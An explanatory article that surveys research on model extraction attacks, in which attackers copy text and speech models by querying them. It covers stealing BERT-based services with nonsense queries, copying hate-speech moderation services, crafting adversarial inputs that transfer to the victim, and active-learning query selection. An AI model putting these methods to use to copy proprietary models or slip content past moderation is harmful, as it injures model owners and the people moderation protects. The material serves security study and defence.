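# Model extraction attacks against text and speech models

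## What model extraction is and how a copy is judged

A model extraction attack reproduces a machine learning model by querying it. Many companies let customers send inputs to a model over the internet and receive its answers, but keep the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, on their own servers. An attacker collects enough answers to train an imitation or calculate some of the parameters. The model under attack is called the victim model, and the attacker's version is called the copy. Other names for the victim include "target", "oracle" and "mentor", and other names for the copy include "substitute", "surrogate" and "knockoff" (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*).

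A copy can replace a service that charges for every query, or spare a competitor the cost of collecting data and training a model. It can also help someone prepare an attack on the original. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test messages on it in private and send only those that pass. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call the commercial motive "theft" and the preparation of further attacks "reconnaissance". A thief judges a copy by whether its answers are correct, whereas a spammer judges it by whether it gives the same answers as the filter, including the wrong ones.

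### The attack loop

Most attacks follow a general algorithm that Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) set out in *PRADA*. The attacker collects unlabelled inputs (the query pool), sends some of them to the victim and records each answer with its input. The attacker then picks an architecture for the copy, meaning the type and arrangement of its layers, and trains it on the recorded pairs. In further rounds, the attacker may use the current copy to choose or generate new inputs, query the victim again and retrain. When the query budget runs out, the attacker stops and tests the copy on inputs not used to train it.

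Take a service that rates the sentiment of a text. Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, attacked commercial services of this kind, which return a probability for each of four sentiments: positive, negative, neutral and mixed. In the basic version of the attack they drew reviews at random from a public dataset, queried the service and trained the copy to minimise

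−Σ *v*(*x*) · log *c*(*x*),

where *v*(*x*) is the victim's list of probabilities for the review *x*, *c*(*x*) is the copy's list, and the sum runs over all queries. This quantity, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two lists match on every review. More elaborate attacks change how the attacker picks the reviews, for instance by active learning, which chooses the next queries by what the current copy has yet to learn.

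Queries cost money, and sending many of them can expose the attacker, so researchers usually report an attack's success together with the number of queries it used.

### What the attacker knows and what the service returns

An attack is much easier when the attacker starts with the victim's own training data than when they start with nothing. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) sorted attacks by these starting conditions, which security researchers call the threat model. They found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 dealt with image classifiers, and work on other kinds of model was too scattered for general conclusions about method. Only a small fraction of the 47 stated a threat model, so the reviewers had to work out most of them from the experiments.

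Their scheme classifies attackers by the data they hold. If the victim is a classifier of film reviews, an attacker might have reviews from the same source as its training set, or proxy data, such as reviews from another website. A weaker attacker has only unrelated text, such as encyclopedia articles, and the weakest has no real text and must generate every query. Attackers also differ in whether they know the victim's architecture, though this seems to matter less than early work suggested. When Liang and colleagues tested attacks on commercial services, the copy's architecture had a limited effect on the result, and pretraining on public data had a larger effect.

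The remaining condition is the form of the answer. Jagielski and colleagues rank the possibilities for a classifier from least to most informative. The first is the hard label, which names only the top category. Next come the label with its score, the scores of the few most likely categories, and the scores of all categories. The last is the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum. A hard label chosen from four sentiments carries at most two bits of information, while four probabilities with several decimals each also show how close the decision was.

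An encoder takes text or audio and returns a vector, which is a list of numbers for other models to use. Translation systems, chatbots and speech recognisers return text, and speech synthesisers return audio.

### From spam filters to exact extraction

Text classifiers were among the first targets. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who sends messages to a test account and observes which ones the filter blocks. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word or other feature present and blocked the message if the total exceeded a threshold. The simulated spammer changed words and checked whether the filter's decision changed. The median attack needed between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and on the list of words the spammer could use. More than half of the successful runs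 got a message through with at most 17% more changes than the minimum needed. Lowd and Meek stated that their spammer did not aim for a perfect model of the filter, and partial knowledge was enough to get a message through.

The modern form of the attack dates from Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, who turned to the cloud services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML. Those services returned precise scores along with labels, and for simple models the scores give away everything. The clearest case is logistic regression, a linear model whose total becomes a probability *p*. An attacker can undo that last step by computing the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which equal the original total:

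log-odds = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

Suppose a small spam filter counts the words "free" (*x*₁) and "meeting" (*x*₂), multiplies the counts by weights of 2 and −1, and adds a bias *b* of 0.5. The attacker doesn't know the two weights or the bias and sends three queries.

| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Score returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

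The message with neither word gives the bias, 0.5. Subtracting it from the other two results gives the weights, 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so the attacker now has the whole model. If the service rounds its scores to two decimals, the same arithmetic yields 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49, which is still close. The attacker learns far less from hard labels. The three queries would return "spam", "spam" and "not spam", and no number of further labels could determine the scale of the parameters, because a filter with weights 4 and −2 and a bias of 1 gives every message the same label as the original filter does.

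A logistic regression with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to recover it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average across their test models, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices of the time. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a model that was expensive to build may be very cheap to extract. When they used only labels, without scores, their copies still matched the victim on more than 99% of the input space, but the attacks took up to 100 times as many queries.

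### Why attackers usually imitate deep networks

Neural networks stack many such calculations, with a nonlinear step between layers, so simple algebra no longer solves the equations. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with 2,225 unknown parameters and a single hidden layer of 20 units. They searched numerically for parameter values that fitted the victim's scores. The copy agreed with the victim on 98.7% of test items when they used one query per unknown parameter, and on 99.96% when they used five.

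Later attempts at exact recovery exploit a common nonlinear step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If an attacker moves the input of a ReLU network along a straight line, the output follows straight segments and bends wherever a unit switches on or off. The change of slope at a bend, measured in each input direction, gives that unit's incoming weights up to a common factor. Jagielski and colleagues used this to extract networks with one hidden layer. Extracting a network of 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.98% of test images. Deeper networks were harder to extract because the attacker could not tell which layer a bend came from and had only indirect control over the inputs to later layers. Small numerical errors in the first layer also grew through each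 later layer.

Cryptographers have since removed some of these obstacles. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) explains why earlier attacks stalled after the third hidden layer and extracts deeper networks from end to end, with rounding errors as the main remaining limit. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovers both the architecture and the parameters of convolutional networks, a standard type for images. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) uses only hard labels. Its victims had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers as input, and that the victim computes at high precision.

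Large text models meet few of these conditions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) point out that commercial language models take words instead of adjustable numbers as input, use nonlinear steps other than ReLU, contain components that the methods cannot handle, are orders of magnitude larger than earlier victims and return answers of limited precision. Their own attack takes a different route and recovers only the last layer. The limits on size and precision still held in November 2026, when *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) described the fast exact attacks as confined to fairly small, simple networks, typically running in 64-bit arithmetic. The paper's own victims compute in 16 bits. Imitation dominates the work on text and speech because it needs only inputs, answers and a model flexible enough to fit them.

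### Accuracy, agreement and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues distinguished three goals that earlier papers had often conflated. Accuracy is the share of test items on which the copy gives the correct answer. Agreement, which they and many others call fidelity, is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. Functional equivalence, the strictest goal, requires the same output for every possible input.

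A copy's accuracy and its agreement with the victim can diverge considerably. Suppose that on a task with two classes the victim gets 10 of 100 test items wrong and the copy gets 12 wrong. If the copy repeats all ten of the victim's errors and adds two of its own, the models agree on 98 items. If their errors never coincide, they agree on only 78. The copy's accuracy is 88% in both cases. When Liang and colleagues attacked Amazon's service for recognising facial emotions, the photo collection that produced the highest agreement, of those they tried, also produced the lowest accuracy.

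A copy tends to disagree with the original on some inputs even under ideal conditions. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained a clothing-image classifier on the same data, changing only the random choices made in training, and the resulting models agreed on 93.4% of test images. When the random choices were also the same, leaving only small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic, agreement rose no higher than 93.7%. Agreement can be higher on other tasks, and a copy of a house-number classifier in the same paper reached 97.6%. The clothing results suggest that a few percentage points of disagreement may come from chance in training rather than from too few queries.

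Agreement also depends on the inputs used to measure it. The clothing classifiers that agreed on 93.4% of ordinary images agreed on only about 60% of random ones. Ito and colleagues report agreement above 98%, but they measured it on random numbers, so the figure is not comparable with one from ordinary images. High agreement also does not show that the attacker has found the victim's parameters, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extraction meets Distillation*. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights leading into a unit, along with its bias, and halving the weights leading out leaves every output the same, so even functional equivalence identifies only a family of networks with different parameters.

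### Pretraining, fine-tuning and distillation

Few developers now train a text or speech model from scratch. They start with a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large general collection of text or recordings, often by predicting hidden parts of it. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a specific task. An attacker can do the same with a public pretrained model. The copy then already captures a good deal about the language, so the attacker needs the victim model's answers only to teach it the task. Oliynyk and colleagues note that earlier threat models omitted this advantage, which can make an attack look more efficient than its choice of queries justifies.

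Training the copy on the victim's answers is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Scores help because they cover the wrong answers as well as the right one. A review that the teacher rates 55% positive and 40% mixed gives the student more information than the label "positive" alone. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. A developer who owns the teacher can also use its internal values and original training data, which an attacker lacks. Distillation is an extraction attack when the teacher's owner has not consented to it, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this "adversarial distillation".

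### How text and speech enter a model

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, and the text model looks up a vector for each number. Carlini and colleagues give vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Tokens with consecutive numbers in the vocabulary, such as 501 and 502, are no closer in meaning than any other two, and there is no token between them.

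Speech arrives as a waveform, a series of air pressure measurements. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech models, a ten-second recording consists of 160,000 numbers. Some models process these numbers directly, while others first compute a spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency band in successive slices of a few hundredths of a second.

Searching for bends in a network's output requires changing the input by tiny amounts, which an attacker cannot do with tokens. A random string of tokens is also rarely a sentence, so invented queries may be very different from anything in the victim model's training data. Audio allows tiny changes, but each query is long, and the same words sound different with every speaker, room and microphone, so a small set of recordings reveals little of what the victim model can do.

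## Copying text classifiers and question-answering models without their training data

An attacker can copy a text model without any of its training data, even by using queries that make no sense. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* on models fine-tuned from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models offered as online services, lists attacks that copied BERT-based services among the earliest extraction attacks on language models.

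BERT converts each token into a vector that depends on the words around it. To fine-tune it, a developer usually adds a single layer on top and trains the whole network on labelled examples. Krishna and colleagues built their victim models this way. They then trained copies as an attacker would, also starting from the public BERT but using the victim models' outputs as labels.

The attacks targeted four victim models, each named after the dataset it was trained on. SST2 classifies a sentence as positive or negative. MNLI takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. SQuAD takes a paragraph and a question and marks the words in the paragraph that answer the question. BoolQ also takes a paragraph and a question, but answers yes or no.

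### Queries from random words and from Wikipedia

The attacker made queries in two ways. The first was to string together random words from the vocabulary of a collection of Wikipedia articles. The second was to take real sentences or paragraphs from the same collection, replacing rare words with random common ones when the query was a single sentence.

Each input for MNLI, SQuAD and BoolQ consists of two related texts, so Krishna and colleagues added rules for making the second text from the first. For MNLI, they copied the premise and replaced three of its words at random. One random-word premise was "Mike zone fights Woods Second State known, defined come", and its hypothesis was "Mike zone released, Woods Second HMS males defined come". The victim classified this pair as a contradiction with a probability of 99.89%. For SQuAD, they drew 5 to 15 words from the paragraph, put a word such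 as "what" or "where" in front and added a question mark. For a Wikipedia paragraph about the Allied withdrawal from Gallipoli in 1915, this produced the question "For The proximity to the from untenable more?", and the victim answered "Ottoman forces".

In the main experiment, the attacker sent as many queries as the victim had training examples. SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between two answers. If the correct answer is "Ottoman forces" and the model answers "Ottoman", its one word is right but it has found only half of the correct answer, so the F1 score is 67 out of 100.

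| Victim | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim's accuracy | Copy from Wikipedia text: accuracy (agreement) | Copy from random words: accuracy (agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% (94.9%) | 90.1% (92.8%) |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% (82.2%) | 76.3% (80.4%) |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 F1 | 86.1 F1 (86.6 F1) | 79.1 F1 (78.1 F1) |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% (72.5%) | training failed |
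| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% (84.7%) | not tried |

The sentiment classifier was the easiest to copy, and a copy trained on random words was only three points less accurate than the victim. The SQuAD copy made from Wikipedia paragraphs reached 95% of the victim's score, although the questions in its training data were nonsensical. BoolQ was the hardest to copy because the attacker could learn little from the victim's replies. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 62.1% of the time, and each reply was only a yes or a no. The costs are estimates based on Google's 2019 prices. Google sold no service for the last three tasks, so Krishna and colleagues used its prices for similar language services.

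In most cases, a copy's agreement with the victim was only slightly higher than its accuracy, and agreement fell sharply on new queries like those used to train the copy. The SQuAD copy trained on Wikipedia queries matched the victim's answers at only 59.2 F1 on fresh queries of that type, and the copy trained on random words matched them at 50.5 F1 on fresh random words. The copies had learned to answer real questions without learning to reproduce the victim's behaviour on nonsense. Research on today's chatbots still treats performing well and matching the victim as separate goals. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), for example, scores a copy's capability separately from its fidelity to the victim.

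### Smaller budgets and hard labels

Krishna and colleagues repeated the attack with between a tenth and ten times as many queries as the victim had training examples.

| Victim and type of query | 0.1 times | 1 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, Wikipedia | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| SST2, random words | 75.9% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| MNLI, Wikipedia | 68.0% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| MNLI, random words | 59.1% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
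| SQuAD, Wikipedia | 72.4 F1 | 86.1 F1 | 89.4 F1 |
| SQuAD, random words | 60.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 85.8 F1 |
| BoolQ, Wikipedia | 62.1% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

About 6,700 Wikipedia sentences were enough to make a good copy of the sentiment classifier, and ten times the standard query budget brought the SQuAD copy within about a point of the victim. For MNLI, extra queries soon stopped helping. A BERT model trained on a tenth of the real MNLI examples, with their correct labels, scored 81.9%, which no copy reached even with 3.9 million queries. An attacker with some real labelled data may therefore do better by training on it than by sending a very large number of artificial queries.

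When the victim returned only its top category (a hard label), the accuracy of the Wikipedia copies fell only slightly, from 91.4% to 91.3% on SST2, from 77.8% to 77.1% on MNLI and from 66.8% to 66.0% on BoolQ. Scores matter a great deal to an attacker who wants to solve for a model's parameters, as with the small spam filter in the previous section. But an attacker who only trains an imitation can average over thousands of labels instead, so hiding the scores gives a provider very little protection against this kind of copying.

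### Why nonsense works

The main reason appears to be that the copy starts from a pretrained model. Krishna and colleagues also tried to copy the SQuAD model with QANet, a question-answering network that started with random parameters. Trained on the real SQuAD questions with the victim's answers, QANet reached 70.3 F1, so it could learn much of the task. It reached only 54.0 F1 with Wikipedia queries and 43.2 with random words. Adding pretrained word vectors, a simpler form of pretraining that gives each word one fixed vector, raised the three scores to 79.5, 58.9 and 55.9. The gap between real and artificial queries remained, which suggests that the copy needs prior knowledge of how words work together as well as what they mean. QANet is also much smaller than BERT, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining.

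The attacker's queries must also produce varied answers from the victim model. When the attacker paired Wikipedia sentences at random, the victim nearly always predicted "neutral" or "contradiction", and the copy reached only 52.0%. When the hypothesis was a shuffled version of the premise, the victim mostly predicted "entailment", and the copy reached 56.1%. Replacing three or four words of the premise instead produced a balanced mix of answers and much better copies. For SQuAD, just adding an opening question word and a question mark to the random-word questions raised the copy's F1 from 71.0 to 79.1.

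An extraction attack works less well when the victim's answers lack variety. In a later version of SQuAD, about a third of the questions have no answer in the paragraph, so a model trained on it can decline to answer. Nizar and Kobren (2020), in *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*, found that such a victim gave no answer to most of their made-up questions. Their copy of this victim, made using Wikipedia paragraphs, scored 57.9 F1, against 83.6 for a copy of a victim trained on the original SQuAD.

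The choice of words matters too. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, repeated the MNLI attack with random words from research papers on COVID-19, such as "RNA" and "respiratory", instead of words from Wikipedia. The copy's accuracy fell from 78.6% to chance. They also used the vectors of RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, to measure how far 1,000 real sentence pairs and 1,000 nonsense pairs made from Wikipedia words each were from the closest real training example. The two sets of distances overlapped, so nonsense made of ordinary words is apparently much the same kind of input to a pretrained model as real sentences.

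People, however, struggled to understand the queries. Krishna and colleagues asked volunteers to answer made-up SQuAD questions on which five separately trained victim models agreed. The volunteers gave the models' answer 23% of the time when the paragraph came from Wikipedia and 22% when it was made of random words, whereas they answered 77% of real SQuAD questions correctly. On the made-up questions, they mostly guessed by looking for words shared by the question and the paragraph.

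Random inputs had worked badly against image classifiers, which tend to put most noise in one category. In *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, their own account of the work, Krishna and Papernot (2020) suggest that an attacker might do better with images assembled from small patches of real photographs. Words still carry meaning in random order, and such patches would be more like words than single pixels are.

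### Copies that start from a different model

Attackers seldom know which pretrained model the victim's owner used. Krishna and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch using BERT-large (24 layers) and BERT-base (12 layers). On SQuAD with Wikipedia queries, a BERT-large copy scored 86.1 F1 when the victim was also BERT-large and 84.2 when it was BERT-base. A BERT-base copy scored 81.2 with the BERT-large victim and 83.0 with the BERT-base victim. Each copy scored slightly higher when the victim was the same size, but BERT-large made the better copy of either victim.

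The same held for XLNet, a pretrained model from 2019 that outperformed BERT on many tasks. An XLNet copy of the BERT-large victim scored 89.2 F1 with Wikipedia queries, three points more than the BERT copy and close to the victim's 90.6. An attacker can therefore pick the strongest public model and worry less about matching the victim. The attack can also become easier as public models improve, even if the victim stays the same. Keskar and colleagues used random words to copy an MNLI model, and their copy scored 84.3% when both victim and copy were RoBERTa-large. Krishna and colleagues' copy scored 76.3% when both were BERT-large.

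The copy can acquire abilities that the victim lacks. Keskar and colleagues trained a victim on English only and sent it English nonsense, but started the copy from XLM-R, a model pretrained on about 100 languages. They then tested the copy on translated sentence pairs in 14 other languages, without training it on the task in those languages. It scored 77.0% in English, 71.8% in Spanish, 67.6% in Chinese and 60.3% in Urdu, compared with about 33% for guessing. The copy still did much worse than the same XLM-R model trained on all the real English data, which scored 89.1% in English and 73.8% in Urdu.

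Further training on 5% of the real English examples raised the copy's score to 86.2% in English and 68.3% in Urdu. Keskar and colleagues report no results for a model trained on that 5% alone, so it is hard to tell how much the victim's answers still contributed.

### Queries from related text

An attacker usually knows what a service is for and can collect suitable text. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied four BERT classifiers with proxy data. Two classifiers rated the sentiment of Trustpilot and Yelp reviews, and two identified the topic of news items and blog posts. The team used either Amazon reviews or news articles as queries, again as many as there were examples in the victim's training set.

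When the queries were Amazon reviews, the copy of the Trustpilot classifier scored 85.3% against the victim's 85.5%, and the copy of the Yelp classifier scored 94.1% against 95.6%. When the queries were news articles, the copy of the news classifier scored 90.5% against 94.5%. The blog classifier, which chooses among ten topics, was harder to copy, and its copy scored 88.2% against 97.1% with reviews as queries. That copy scored 92.8% with five times as many queries, but only 36.8% with a tenth as many, about 700. At Google's prices, the standard attacks cost from $7.10 for the blog classifier to $520 for the Yelp classifier.

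More recent tests have targeted the services that websites use to detect hate speech. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) copied Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, a public model. They queried each with about 5,800 texts, half of them hateful, that six language models had written about 34 social groups. They then trained BERT or RoBERTa to predict the victim's probability that a text is hateful. The copies agreed with the victims on 93.3% to 95.5% of the texts not used as queries.

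In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack after OpenAI replaced its service with a newer one. Agreement was between 92.2% and 95.1% on the original texts, and nearly the same on a new collection from nine language models. Both companies offered these services for free. Perspective's free limit was one request a second, so 5,800 queries would take a little over an hour and a half.

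These figures probably overstate how well the copies work, because the training and test texts came from the same few prompts, and ordinary posts are more varied. Shen and colleagues also found that texts altered to get past a copy got past the real service much less often. Neither team used random words, and there seems to be no newer test of nonsense queries on a commercial text classifier.

### Adversarial examples that transfer to the victim

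An attacker can use a copied model to search for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model to make a mistake. Because the attacker has access to the copy's internals, they can calculate its gradient, which shows how strongly each word affects the decision, and change the most influential words. If the victim model has similar weaknesses, the altered text will cause it to make a mistake too.

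He, Lyu and colleagues put typing errors into the words with the largest gradients in their copies and sent the altered texts to the victims. The victims misclassified 48.6% of them on Trustpilot, 35.5% on Yelp, 47.5% on news and 64.9% on blogs. Three methods that did not use gradients reached at most 27.5%, 18.5%, 25.6% and 52.9%, respectively. When the copy was trained with five times as many queries, the rate for gradient-based changes rose to 76.5% on blogs and 53.6% on news, but did not rise on Trustpilot.

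Matching the victim's architecture matters much more for transferring adversarial examples than for accuracy. Among copies of news classifiers based on the two sizes of BERT, accuracy ranged only from 89.9% to 91.0%. When both models were BERT-large, 59.3% of adversarial examples transferred, compared with 37.2% for a BERT-large copy of a BERT-base victim and 27.7% for a BERT-base copy of a RoBERTa-large victim. Knowing the victim's architecture is therefore useful to someone preparing an attack on the original, but a competitor who only wants a working substitute can ignore it.

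Nizar and Kobren met a related problem with question answering. They added distracting words to the end of a paragraph and kept swapping them until the copy's best answer was entirely wrong. This reduced the copy's score to 9.7 F1 but the victim's only from 89.9 to 68.3, because many of the changes exploited quirks of the copy. When they continued the search until several of the copy's most likely answers were all wrong, the victim's score fell to 42.4. An older method that needs no copy reduced the victim's score to 53.2, so the copy gave the attacker a moderate advantage.

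### Inferring private attributes

A copy might also reveal something about the people whose texts trained the victim. Chen, He and colleagues tested this in *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) and in a shorter published version, *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The attacker first copies a classifier, then feeds the copy texts whose authors' gender and age are known. The attacker trains a second, small network to predict these attributes from the copy's internal vectors, then applies it to texts from the victim's training set. For news items, the private attribute was instead whether a text mentioned each of five people.

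The table shows the attacker's success when the copy was made using proxy data. The papers report 100 minus these figures, which they call "empirical privacy".

| Basis for the prediction | News: people mentioned (F1) | Blogs: age and gender (accuracy) | Trustpilot: age and gender (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 50.1 | 50.4% | 61.9% |
| Vectors from the public BERT | 30.6 | 56.0% | 50.6% |
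| Vectors from the copy | 84.2 | 65.7% | 64.0% |

The copy helped a great deal on news, somewhat on blogs and hardly at all on Trustpilot, where it beat simple guessing by about two points. That advantage disappeared when the Trustpilot victim was an XLNet model instead of BERT.

Both papers conclude that the victim's answers pass on private information from its training data, but fine-tuning may simply make BERT's vectors more useful for predicting attributes such as age and gender, whatever the source of the labels. The attacker's success hardly depended on how well the copy imitated the victim. One copy of the blog classifier, made with few queries taken from news articles, got only 18.0% of topics right, yet the attacker could use its vectors to predict age and gender with 64.4% accuracy, almost as well as with the good copies. Neither paper includes the comparison needed to separate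 the two effects, a BERT model fine-tuned on similar texts without the victim's answers.

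## Choosing which texts to send: active learning

The attackers in the previous section sent random or semi-random texts. With active learning, an attacker instead uses the victim's first answers to decide which texts to send next. Researchers developed active learning for tasks where labels are expensive, such as when a developer must pay people to write them. An active learner trains a model on a few labelled examples, uses that model to estimate which unlabelled examples would be most useful, and buys labels only for those. In an extraction attack, the victim supplies the labels, and the attacker pays whatever the provider charges for each query.

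### What choosing queries can save in theory

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) observed in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that any active learning algorithm that can generate its own queries is also an extraction attack. If the algorithm can learn any model of a certain type to within an error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after *q* queries, an attacker can run it against a victim of that type and get a copy with the same error and probability of success, using the same number of queries. Any improvement in this kind of active learning therefore also improves extraction.

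Choosing each query based on earlier answers can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. For example, a victim model might take a number between 0 and 1 and answer "no" below a secret threshold and "yes" above it. An attacker who sends random numbers needs on the order of 1/ε queries to locate the threshold to within ε. An attacker who always queries the middle of the interval that still contains the threshold halves the error each time and needs only log₂(1/ε) queries. For an error of 0.001, that is 10 queries instead of roughly a thousand. For a linear classifier with *d* inputs, the number of queries needed grows roughly as *d*/ε if they are random and as *d* · log(1/ε) if they are chosen.

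Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier with 64 inputs, trained on images of digits. They recovered its weights to within 0.0001 from hard labels alone, using 900 queries that would have cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices. The equation-solving attack from the first section would take only 65 queries, but it requires scores.

They also proved that random wrong answers give little protection. If the provider flips each label with a probability of at most ρ, where ρ is below one half, the attacker can repeat every query and take the most common answer. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the attack then succeeds with

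8 / (1 − 2ρ)² · *q* · ln(*q*/δ)

queries. When the provider flipped 40% of the labels in the digits experiment, a more efficient algorithm than simple repetition needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65. Repetition does not help if the provider always returns the same answer to the same query, or if it is wrong more than half the time on some inputs.

For language models, the theory covers only simple cases. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for learning any low-rank language model from chosen queries. In such a model, a small set of hidden quantities summarises everything in the earlier text that affects what comes next. The classic example is the hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and produces each word according to the current state. An earlier algorithm worked only for some of these models.

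Attackers who target text classifiers usually choose their queries from a pool of existing sentences, because they can't halve the interval between two sentences that have no midpoint.

### The ActiveThief loop

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ActiveThief*, built an attack of this kind with a pool of about 89,000 sentences from Wikipedia. With a budget of 10,000 queries, it runs as follows:

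1. The attacker sends 2,000 random sentences to the victim and sets the answers aside for checking the copy during training.
2. The attacker sends another 1,000 random sentences, the seed set.
3. The attacker trains the copy on all the answers so far, except those set aside.
4. The attacker runs the copy on every remaining sentence in the pool and records its probabilities. This step uses no queries.
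5. A selection rule picks 700 sentences on the basis of these probabilities, and the attacker sends them to the victim.
6. The attacker repeats steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out after ten rounds, then trains the final copy.

The copy starts from scratch in every round. The victim returns only hard labels, but the attacker always has the copy's full probabilities.

Pal and colleagues tested two selection rules on text. Uncertainty sampling picks the sentences for which the copy's probabilities are most evenly spread. It measures this by the entropy,

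*H*(*x*) = −Σ *pⱼ*(*x*) · log₂ *pⱼ*(*x*),

where *pⱼ*(*x*) is the probability that the copy assigns to category *j* for the sentence *x*. Entropy is zero when one category has a probability of 1, and highest when all categories are equally likely.

Greedy K-center aims for variety. It treats the copy's list of probabilities for each sentence as a point in space and picks the sentence whose point is farthest from those of all the sentences already labelled:

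next query = argmax over unsent *x* of [ min over sent *z* of ‖*p*(*x*) − *p*(*z*)‖² ].

The inner part computes the distance from *x* to its nearest labelled neighbour, and the outer part selects the *x* with the largest distance. The rule then counts that sentence as labelled and selects the next one the same way.

Suppose that on a two-category task the attacker has labelled one sentence and can send two more queries, chosen from three remaining candidates. The copy gives the labelled sentence the probabilities (0.9, 0.1).

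| Copy's probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Squared distance to the labelled sentence | Squared distance to the nearest labelled sentence after K-center's first pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.000 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| (0.52, 0.48) | 0.999 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| (0.05, 0.95) | 0.286 | 1.445 | already picked |

Uncertainty sampling picks (0.5, 0.5) and (0.52, 0.48), although the second answer may add little to the first. K-center first picks (0.05, 0.95), by far the most distant, and then (0.5, 0.5).

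The distances depend only on the copy's probabilities, not on the wording. A sentence about football and a sentence about chemistry count as duplicates if the copy gives both the same probabilities. On a task with two categories, K-center therefore only spreads the queries over probabilities from 0 to 1.

### How much selection helped

The victims were small convolutional networks, a type of text classifier that predates BERT. MR contains single statements from film reviews and IMDB contains whole reviews, both labelled positive or negative. AG News contains news items sorted by topic. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the victim on the victim's test data.

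| Victim and selection rule | 10,000 queries | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, random | 76.45% | 78.24% | 79.46% | 81.33% | 82.36% |
| MR, uncertainty | 77.19% | 80.39% | 81.24% | 84.15% | 83.49% |
| MR, K-center | 77.12% | 81.24% | 81.96% | 83.95% | 83.96% |
| IMDB, random | 71.67% | 78.79% | 74.70% | 80.71% | 79.23% |
| IMDB, uncertainty | 73.48% | 78.12% | 81.78% | 82.10% | 82.17% |
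| IMDB, K-center | 77.67% | 78.96% | 80.24% | 81.58% | 82.90% |
| AG News, random | 74.51% | 80.39% | 82.76% | 83.97% | 84.20% |
| AG News, uncertainty | 75.47% | 82.08% | 83.47% | 84.96% | 87.04% |
| AG News, K-center | 75.87% | 79.63% | 84.21% | 84.97% | 85.96% |

K-center beat random choice by an average of 2.1 percentage points across all 15 combinations of victim and budget, and uncertainty sampling did so by 1.9. The gains were uneven. On IMDB, K-center's lead over random choice fell from 6 points at 10,000 queries (77.67% against 71.67%) to 0.17 points at 15,000. Each rule did worse than random choice once.

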